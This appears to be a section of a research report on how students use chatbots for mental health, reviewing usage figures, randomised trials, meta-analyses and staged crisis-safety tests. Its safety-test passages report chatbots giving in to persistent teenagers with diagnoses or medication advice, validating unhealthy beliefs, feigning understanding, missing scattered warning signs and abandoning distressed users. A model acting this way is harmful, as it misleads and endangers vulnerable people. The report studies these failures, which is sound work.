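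### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI looked for much rarer and more serious events. Its latest published figures on how common these events are appear to be those in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total for ChatGPT's users but does not update those figures.

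| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Beth, who asks how to calm down enough to sleep before her exams, wouldn't be counted in any of these rows. One person can also show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

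In its suicide figures, OpenAI counted messages with even implicit signs, such as a student hinting that she would rather not wake up tomorrow, but counted users only if they said something explicit about a plan or intention. The 0.15% figure for users would presumably be higher if it included those who showed only implicit signs.

OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change results for events this rare, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. A rate of 0.15% means 15 flagged users in every 10,000. If ten of those were flagged wrongly, the system would be wrong about only one user in a thousand, but two-thirds of the count would be false alarms.

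### Few messages can mean many users

Suppose 100 students each send a chatbot 100 messages a week, and one of each student's messages is about distress. Then 1% of all the messages are about distress, even though every student has written to the chatbot about distress.

Now suppose one student sends 100 messages about distress and the other 99 students write only about coursework. Distress still accounts for 1% of messages, but only 1% of students write about it. A 1% share of messages could therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 100% of these students write about distress.

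The small shares in the conversation records are therefore compatible with the 25.1% in the Bath survey if most users bring up their mental health only occasionally.

OpenAI published shares of both users and messages, which gives a rough idea of how concentrated the worrying messages are:

flagged messages per flagged user = (share of messages ÷ share of users) × average messages per user

For emotional attachment, dividing 0.03% by 0.15% gives 0.2, so if the average user sent 30 messages a week, each flagged user would send about six that showed signs of attachment. The same calculation gives about four messages for psychosis or mania, though heavy rounding makes that less certain. These users seem to show the signs repeatedly within a week, unlike the students who each send one sad message in 100. The calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures because their thresholds differ.

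### From a percentage to a number of people

A tiny share of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. In December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, gave a total of more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Applying the October 2025 share for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent gives:

1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 people a week

The result for possible psychosis or mania is 840,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI released the percentages, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave totals of 1.2 million and 560,000. Both calculations use the same percentages, so the difference comes entirely from the growth in users. The real percentages may have changed since then, as new people started using ChatGPT and OpenAI replaced its models.

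If all 20,000 students at a university used ChatGPT every week, 0.15% would be 30 students. That assumes students resemble ChatGPT's users worldwide. OpenAI published no separate figure for students or young adults.

A weekly share also can't be compared directly with a survey result that covers six months. Assuming the user base stayed the same, the six-month share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 3.9% (26 × 0.15%) if they were entirely different people each week. The actual share must be somewhere in between, but OpenAI would have to follow accounts over time to find it.

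### Whose conversations these are

None of these datasets is a sample of students. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, and most of them use it for work. WildChat's users can be any age, and researchers could only guess who is a student from clues such as a mention of homework. Those clues may not show whether the student is 15 or 25.

People who share their conversations publicly may also talk about different things. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use, which would add fiction to the broad count. People who know that strangers may read their messages also have good reason to leave out their most private worries. That would lower the strict count and could offset some of the increase in the broad count.

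Company records don't depend on volunteers, but outsiders can't examine them freely. OpenAI decided what counts as a sign of emotional attachment, and nobody outside the company can apply a different definition to the same messages. Anthropic began to relax these limits in spring 2026, when it let three outside research groups design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. The groups could publish unflattering findings, but they saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations.

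One of the three, a laboratory at the University of Oxford, is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. This could mean that warmth cheers people up, or that Claude responds warmly to cheerful people.

Studies like this depend on how Claude labels the conversations, and those labels can overstate users' problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation without letting it answer "none", it will always name one. For example, if asked what was troubling each user, Claude might label a request to fix a spreadsheet as anxiety. Anthropic withheld one set of the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading categories.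 The researchers would have struggled to spot the error because they couldn't read the conversations.

### What happened after the conversation

In its 2025 study, Anthropic also tried to measure whether people's mood changed as they talked. It took supportive conversations with at least six user messages and compared the tone of the user's first three messages with that of their last three. On average, people ended slightly more positively than they began.

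The shift toward more positive language is mildly reassuring, since a chatbot that regularly drew people into despair would probably produce the opposite result. But people usually start by describing what is wrong and then discuss what they might do about it, which would make their language more positive even if they felt no better. Some also say thank you out of politeness. The averages could easily hide a small number of conversations that went badly, and the study did not examine delusions or extreme patterns of use.

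A chat record ends when the user stops typing, so it can't show whether a student who closed the chat after ten minutes fell asleep, phoned a friend or gave up on getting help. Anthropic's study also can't show whether she came back every night for a month, because it did not follow individual users from one conversation to the next. The company has since proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, which could reveal what they did next.

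## Trials of whether chatbots help

Surveys, interviews and chat records can't show how students would have felt without a chatbot. Randomised trials are the best way to find out.

Most trials so far have tested purpose-built chatbots, while most students use general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. The table lists the main studies of both kinds. In the Wayhaven and Safespace studies and the ChatGPT trial with 981 adults, every participant got a chatbot, so these studies can't show whether having one helped.

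| Chatbot and model | Participants | Comparison | Length | Ties to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (a generative model that experts fine-tuned) | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Dartmouth tested its own chatbot |
| Flourish (GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini) | 486 US undergraduates | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Two authors work for the company and a third owns shares |
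| Wayhaven (generative AI) | 50 US students with high depression or anxiety scores | None | 1 week | The company is among the authors' affiliations |
| Safespace (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) | 20 Swiss students using a counselling service | None | 2 or 4 weeks | The company is among the authors' affiliations |
| Kai (a large language model) | 995 distressed Israeli students | Waiting list, or group therapy in person | 12 weeks | The company collaborated on the trial |
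| ChatGPT (mostly GPT-4o) and ChatMind | 147 adults, mostly North American | No chatbot | 3 weeks | ChatMind's sister app helped recruit |
| Sam (a custom generative chatbot) | 296 first-semester students | A journal, or texting another student | 2 weeks | Researchers built it for the trial |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 981 adults | Other ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Four authors worked at OpenAI |

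### Purpose-built chatbots

The Therabot trial involved people with serious mental health problems. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), published in *NEJM AI*, reports that the researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms and prompted the Therabot group to use the app every day. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression.

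That 51% is the fall from users' own earlier scores, not the difference between them and the waiting list. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many improve without it. If symptoms on the waiting list had fallen by 20%, for example, Therabot would account for only about 31 of the 51 percentage points. The trial did find more improvement with the chatbot than without it, but a large fall among people with diagnosed depression is a poor guide to how much a student with exam nerves would improve.

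*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a more typical group of students. Sunnie, the chatbot in the Flourish app, talks to users about their mood and suggests activities such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. The researchers asked students with the app to use it on at least two days a week during the autumn term of 2024. All participants got course credit for completing the surveys.

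After six weeks, students who had the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than students who did not. They also did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships. The app made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

These gains are less certain than their number suggests. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and six improved. For each of the six, chance alone would produce a difference that large 2% to 5% of the time. A strict correction for a dozen tests would require about 0.4%, so none of the six would pass. Six gains are unlikely to be pure luck, but students who feel cheerful tend to score well on several of these scales at once, so the results don't confirm one another independently. The students also knew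 whether they had the app, which may have affected their answers.

Drop-out is unlikely to explain the results, since 74% of the app group and 70% of the waiting list answered the final survey. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no ties to the company. Use of the app was modest, with only 43% of the app group reporting that they used it on two days a week throughout.

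The evidence for Wayhaven is much weaker, though its results look more impressive. In *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*, Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues (2025) gave 50 students at a New Jersey university a week with the chatbot, which draws on CBT and related therapies. Average depression scores fell from 13.5 to 10.2 on a 24-point scale, and anxiety scores from 14.0 to 9.8 on a 21-point scale. Forty-one of the students completed the final survey.

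The researchers admitted only students with high scores for depression or anxiety. These scores go up and down, so students chosen when their scores are high will usually score better a week later even without help. Eighteen of the students were also receiving mental health treatment. The paper reports a highest anxiety score of 23, which is impossible on that questionnaire, so at least one of its figures is wrong. Reyes-Portillo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to Wayhaven, and they call for a randomised trial.

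*Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* describes an app that counsellors at a Swiss university offered to 100 students. Of these, 47 accepted, 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse, and six completed the follow-up survey. The researchers couldn't send reminders because they had collected no email addresses, to protect students' anonymity.

Six people are far too few to measure an effect on depression, but the study shows some practical problems. Students complained about bugs and a complicated installation, and some forgot about the app. Several found it useful between counselling sessions. If a university buys such a chatbot, most students will probably ignore it, including many who are already seeking help.

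### ChatGPT and similar chatbots

The trial closest to how people ordinarily use ChatGPT when distressed involved adults with an average age of 38. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked one group to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. A second group used ChatMind, a purpose-built app that helps users find small practical steps towards solving a problem. The third group had no chatbot.

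After three weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9, a common questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, had improved more in both chatbot groups than in the group without a chatbot. The difference was 2.47 points (0.44 standard deviations) for ChatGPT and 2.67 points (0.47 standard deviations) for ChatMind. Neither chatbot reliably improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire, which also covers depression's effects on daily life.

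The 2.47-point advantage is smaller than the difference of about 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues consider the minimum that matters clinically. The group without a chatbot got worse by 0.64 points, so the ChatGPT users improved by only about 1.8. The researchers had not planned the ChatGPT comparison in advance and did not correct it for multiple tests, which makes a chance result more likely.

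Drop-out was also high. The paper's text implies that 55 of the 147 participants did not complete the final survey, but its table lists 76 drop-outs. Participants with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to stay. Many participants had joined through a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so they were probably keener on such tools than most people.

ChatMind and ChatGPT had almost the same effect on depression, differing by 0.03 standard deviations. But the confidence interval ran from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so an advantage for either that students would care about could easily have gone undetected. The result therefore doesn't show that special design adds nothing.

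A supportive chatbot did less for loneliness than chatbots did for depression. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by the university's researchers, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. Every day for two weeks, first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam had no programme of exercises. The researchers designed it to listen, sympathise and check in, which ChatGPT may or may not do.

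Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal. The number of messages doesn't seem to explain the difference between human and chatbot partners, since Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot* reports that students exchanged about eight to ten a day with either.

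Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks students may need to give support as well as receive it, and they were more likely to respond in kind to a person. That explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately. A fellow first-year is also a potential friend, and that alone might make a lonely student feel better. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, points out that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone who is truly isolated.

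Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Because every participant was asked to use ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether using it is better than not using it.

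On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so either change could be due to holidays or the season. Differences between the groups were tiny. Voice users were less lonely than those who typed, and people given personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own, but by no more than about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which itself depended on the group.

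People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this result does not show that longer use caused harm. Lonely people may have talked for longer, just as distressed students in the surveys may have been more likely to turn to chatbots. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

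### How the comparison changes the result

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) reports improvements in anxiety, depression, wellbeing and life satisfaction among students who used Kai, a chatbot. The trial had two comparison groups, so it illustrates how much a result depends on what the chatbot is compared with. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, students responded better to Kai than to in-person group therapy.

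After 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.15 points lower in the Kai chatbot group than in the waiting-list group (confidence interval 1.65 to 2.65), according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* appears to describe the same trial, although it reports 977 students. It gives a standard deviation of 4.86 for anxiety at the start, which makes Kai's advantage about 0.44 standard deviations.

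A waiting-list control group accounts for improvement that would have happened anyway, such as when exams end or a bad month passes, but not for the effect of being offered help. Students who get an app may feel better because they expect to, while those on the waiting list may feel disappointed or delay looking for other help.

An information leaflet would give the comparison group some advice and a reason to expect improvement. The Kai trial had no leaflet group, but if a leaflet had lowered anxiety by 1 point more than waiting did, Kai's advantage would have shrunk from 2.15 points to 1.15, or about 0.24 standard deviations, even though the students using Kai had improved just as much.

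An older trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), gave 70 young adults from a university community either Woebot, a chatbot that then followed scripts, or an information e-book for two weeks. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, depression scores were about 0.44 standard deviations better with Woebot than with the e-book, but anxiety did not differ significantly.

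**Against a person.** Anxiety was 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy. That is almost the same as Kai's advantage over the waiting list, so the difference between group therapy and waiting was:

2.17 − 2.15 = 0.02 points

Group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial, and students assigned to it did very slightly worse than those who waited. The chatbot Kai did better than human therapists only in that it helped with anxiety and these particular groups did not. The groups may not have helped because the students' average anxiety was mild at the start, leaving little room to improve, or because students did not attend often enough.

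If the groups had worked better, the conclusion would have been quite different:

| Comparison | Kai's advantage in anxiety points |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2.15 |
| Leaflet that lowers anxiety by 1 point (invented) | 1.15 |
| Group therapy, as it turned out | 2.17 |
| Group therapy that lowers anxiety by 2 points (invented) | 0.15 |

Kai is the same in every row, so a university deciding whether to offer a chatbot should ask what help its students would otherwise get. The waiting-list figure is relevant to a student facing six weeks without any help, but much less so to one who could see a good counsellor tomorrow. *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, the trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, lists a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which would be a tougher test.

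### What the combined trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials to get a more precise estimate. The most relevant recent one is *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026). Shao, Chen and colleagues searched for trials with university students up to August 2026. Compared with waiting lists or other low-intensity alternatives, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44.

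The depression estimate comes from only three comparisons and the anxiety estimate from four. The Kai trial contributes to both and probably dominates them because of its size. Kai's advantage for anxiety, about 0.44, is nearly the same as the combined figure, so the meta-analysis adds little independent confirmation. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

Researchers found only two suitable trials that compared one chatbot with another. Both tested MYLO, a rule-based program, against ELIZA, which comes from a much older line of simple conversation programs. MYLO had no clear advantage for depression, and the confidence interval was very wide, from 0.58 standard deviations in MYLO's favour to 0.91 in ELIZA's. We can learn almost nothing about generative AI from these trials, but they show how little researchers know about which features of a chatbot help.

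In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (November 2026), Yuan, Dong and colleagues combined ten studies of chatbots that deliver CBT. They found a similar benefit for depression, 0.40 standard deviations, but none for anxiety. The two teams may have reached different results for anxiety because they chose trials with different participants and kinds of chatbot.

Combined estimates are least certain for chatbots that use large language models, the kind students use. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies published between 2020 and July 2025 in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*. The average effect on depression was 0.27 standard deviations for rule-based chatbots and 0.41 for those using large language models. But the interval for the language models ran from −0.73 to 1.55, so the data are consistent with anything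 from considerable harm to a very large benefit. The later Kai trial reduced this uncertainty, though only for one product.

The benefit doesn't always disappear when chatbots are tested against stronger comparisons. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects whether the comparison group was given something to do or simply waited. These activities vary widely, however, and are rarely treatment by a therapist.

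*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a meta-analysis of 18 trials. Seven trials compared chatbots with a waiting list or no treatment, seven with books or other information, two with whatever treatment people normally got, one with daily mood ratings and one with virtual reality therapy. The summary describes the chatbots' effect on depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy, but hardly any of these trials can have compared the two directly. The conclusion that chatbots match therapists therefore depends on comparing results from different trials, whose participants may have been quite different.

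### Relief tonight and change over weeks

In the British Columbia trial, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but they were no less lonely two weeks later. These results are compatible because mood can change within minutes, while a loneliness questionnaire measures something much more stable, such as whether a person lacks companionship.

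Suppose a student vents to a chatbot at 2am every night and feels 3 points less distressed on a 10-point scale for the next hour. That lowers the student's average distress over 16 waking hours by less than 0.2 points, which a questionnaire about the past two weeks would probably miss. The relief could still be valuable if it helps the student fall asleep.

Relief could also lead to lasting change, for example if Callum calms down enough to talk to his housemate the next day. Or it could make the problem easier to put up with, so that he never has the conversation. Researchers can't tell which will happen by measuring his mood as he closes the chat.

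In the Wayhaven study, about two-thirds of the fall in anxiety had appeared after the first session, and sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average. Little in a student's life can change in that time, so the early fall probably reflects how students felt at that moment. Depression scores barely changed after the first session but were lower a week later. This later fall might be a real change, but the study had no comparison group, so it might equally be the natural recovery of students who joined at a low point.

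*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) followed 254 British and American adults for a month to see whether a chatbot's effect lasts. Some had a single session with *overit*, a chatbot built to help people think differently about a break-up, while the others only answered surveys. The chatbot group was less distressed after a week, and a smaller difference remained after a month, though the researchers treat the one-month result as exploratory.

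This advantage may have shrunk because the effect of the session wore off, or because the comparison group caught up as they got over their break-ups. In the second case, the chatbot would have sped up a recovery that was coming anyway, which most students would still welcome.

Students are also more likely to benefit in the long term if they keep going. After the British Columbia trial ended, those who had texted another student were the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had used Sam.

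### What the trials have not tested

**Long use.** The studies that Shao and colleagues reviewed lasted about one to 16 weeks. The Kai researchers followed up with students at three months, but only 64.4% responded. Nobody has run a trial resembling Dina's year of Sunday conversations, and dependence on a chatbot could easily take that long to develop. Trials also encourage use with reminders, payments or course credit. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* cites evidence that people use digital mental health programs much less in ordinary life than in trials.

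Most trials assign people to a chatbot, but students who use ChatGPT for support have chosen it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice matters. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute text conversation, participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had initially preferred the AI.

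A trial that assigns chatbots at random may therefore underestimate how much willing users like them. But Shi and colleagues measured people's opinions of one short conversation, so willing users may not benefit more than others in the long run. The human listeners in the study were also other participants, not friends or counsellors.

People who were given an AI became more willing to choose one next time, even if they had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial and found that preferences moved towards AI and away from people when conversations became personal. Few trials measure such changes in preference, though they could matter more for students than small changes in questionnaire scores.

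Most of the chatbots in these trials ran on GPT-4o or older models. Kuta and colleagues, for example, recruited participants between November 2024 and February 2025 and published in April 2026, which is a normal delay. Shi and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in one experiment, but each participant used it for only five minutes. Newer models may give better advice and detect danger more reliably, but they may also be more persuasive or easier to become attached to. The older results could therefore understate or overstate how much current chatbots help.

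**Crisis.** Researchers usually keep the people at greatest risk out of these studies. The Safespace study excluded anyone who reported thoughts of self-harm, and the Kai trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. It would be hard to justify leaving a suicidal student on a waiting list or alone with an unproven chatbot, but these exclusions mean we can learn very little from a good average result about what happens when a student writes that he can't keep himself safe tonight.

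## How chatbots answer people in danger, and cases of harm

Researchers can stage conversations to test how chatbots respond in a crisis without putting anyone at risk. A researcher or a second AI writes as a distressed user, and clinicians or software grade the chatbot's replies. These tests measure how often replies fall short in a chosen situation. Lawsuits and clinical reports describe what happened to real people, but they cover few cases and leave much more doubt about what caused the harm.

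### How researchers build a staged conversation

The simplest test consists of one message and one reply. A longer test needs a way to produce the user's later messages. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, wrote a fixed script, so all six models they tested received the same 21 messages. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, used a language model to play teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote each teenager's background, opening message and facts to reveal later, and the model generated the rest.

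Testing chatbots with a script makes them easier to compare, but a scripted user can't answer when a chatbot asks whether she is all right. A simulated user can answer, but the conversation then varies somewhat from one chatbot to another.

Researchers also vary how much danger the user is in and how openly the user talks about it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used ten invented users at four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate. Mock and colleagues made two copies of a conversation at important moments, such as when a chatbot suggested telling a parent. The teenager agreed in one copy and refused in the other, so any later difference came from that choice.

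Studies grade chatbots' replies on very different scales. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses three grades, for replies that recognise the danger, partly recognise it or miss it. Peart and colleagues use five: no acknowledgement, empathy alone, a gentle suggestion to get support, a firm instruction to get it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two mental health support workers decided which grade each conversation called for.

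An AI usually grades the replies, because there are thousands of them, and researchers check a sample of its grades against clinicians' ratings. In Vowels, Vowels and colleagues' *K-Bench* (2026), the AI judge matched the clinicians' agreed rating on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. The judge in SAFE-Teen matched the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those comparisons were about whether a safety rule applied at all, and only 58 were about how well the chatbot had responded. Professionals don't always agree on how good a reply is. Peart and colleagues cite a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, because they gave different weight to safety, engagement and cultural context.

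Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so researchers repeat their tests. Peart and colleagues ran each conversation 30 or 100 times per model. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably not show one, but 30 attempts have about a 79% chance of including at least one.

### RAND's questions about suicide

In 2025, RAND researchers published a test of three chatbots then in wide use: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, they asked each chatbot 30 questions about suicide 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies. Experts had sorted the questions by risk.

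When three chatbots were asked suicide-related questions, ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question directly, and all three declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. Their answers to questions at the levels in between were inconsistent. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* adds that ChatGPT kept referring people to an outdated hotline number.

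Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. A test like this also can't fully show whether a chatbot is safe, because a refusal may withhold dangerous information but still leave the user with nobody to talk to.

### Fifteen ethical risks

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined counselling sessions with models instructed to use CBT. Seven trained peer counsellors took the client's role in 110 sessions and discussed them in regular meetings over 18 months. Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 sessions, in which a model replied to clients from published transcripts. The team sorted the problems it found into 15 risks.

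| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Poor fit to the person | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the user's experience |
| Poor collaboration | Lecturing at length; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming users for their distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Poor safety and crisis management | Relying on users to spot mistakes; mishandling crises; not recognising its own limits; abandoning the user |

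In one simulated session, a client who had described being rejected wrote that they felt lonely and depressed. The model replied that it couldn't help and recommended talking to a professional or a trusted person, without naming any service. One psychologist called this a further rejection.

The list is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but the researchers did not measure how often each problem occurs or whether human counsellors do better. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Some entries also depend on ethical judgement. For example, the practitioners considered "I understand" deceptive because software has no self that could understand, so a reply could count as a violation even if it comforted someone.

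### What the 2026 tests found

Newer models do very well in some tests and badly in others. In K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models under various settings, in conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 invented users, some of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100.

Nearly every model got close to full marks for clinical judgement, with an average of 99.8. The average was only 79.9 for exploring the risk, which includes asking how serious and immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Models' scores for exploring the risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

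The SAFE-Teen results look much worse. The average failure rate across 18 chatbots was 43.3%, ranging from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adding an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first lowered the average to 24.9%. But the failure rate stayed at 52% for indirect signs of suicide risk and near 75% for self-harm.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Mock and colleagues wrote several versions of each scenario, and a chatbot failed a safety rule if it broke the rule in any of them, so the 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. When they compared single versions without the added instruction, the failure rate was 19.9% if the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% if the teenager declined. K-Bench scores average many items, so good replies can offset one serious omission.

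In both tests, chatbots often failed to ask a follow-up question. Mock and colleagues also analysed the reasoning text that some chatbots produce before replying. When this text mentioned a risk but did not include every step the situation called for, 58% of replies failed, almost as many as when it did not mention the risk at all (66%). When it included a full plan, 14% failed. When a chatbot planned to skip a step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had already refused help.

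When a teenager kept pushing after a chatbot declined a request, the failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points for diagnosing mental illness and by 9.7 points for medication advice. A student who keeps asking whether she has bipolar disorder may eventually get a confident answer, even though the chatbot can't assess her.

The added instruction produced its clearest improvement on emotional dependence, where it cut failures from 54% to 15%. Most of the improved replies only partly met the standard, however, and the share of all replies that fully met it rose from about 4% to 18%.

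These simulated users were younger than university students. Few tests include human professionals for comparison. Peart and colleagues cite one that does, by Moore and colleagues, in which models responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time, compared with 7% for therapists.

### Distress in one message or spread over many

Students rarely describe a crisis clearly and all at once. A student might ask for help with an essay and mention in passing that she isn't sleeping, has stopped eating properly and has missed a week of lectures. Peart and colleagues tested chatbots with an invented user who asked for help with everyday tasks and revealed five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either one at a time or all in the last message.

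| Model | Met the support workers' standard: signs together | Signs spread out | At least suggested support: signs together | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

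Despite the 3% figure, GPT-5.5 suggested some form of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs. The support workers usually wanted a firmer response, and they expected almost the same response however the user revealed the signs.

The grading probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. The judge saw only the last message and the reply to it, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor ten messages earlier got no credit. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave them no system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to its app. Still, a student whose most serious warning sign comes in her last message could easily get help only with her essay.

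A chatbot may also get worse at recognising danger as a conversation goes on. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements at different points in transcripts of up to 200 turns. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians whether each statement showed suicidal thoughts, and scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

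The models' scores fell as the transcripts got longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns. The content of the transcripts mattered more than length alone. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts. The best models are therefore good at spotting suicidal statements when told to look for them. Peart and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a model would bring up suicide when the user had asked about dinner.

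### The companies' own results

AI companies also publish safety scores, some of which have improved rapidly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health, from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, and from 87.4% to 93.3% on statements of intent to self-harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* explains that these tests deliberately use conversations close to a worst case, usually very long ones that already contain bad replies from older models, so a 7% failure rate doesn't mean that 7% of ordinary conversations go wrong. But OpenAI chose both the conversations and the definition of an acceptable reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) adds tests with simulated users and separate tests for under-18s.

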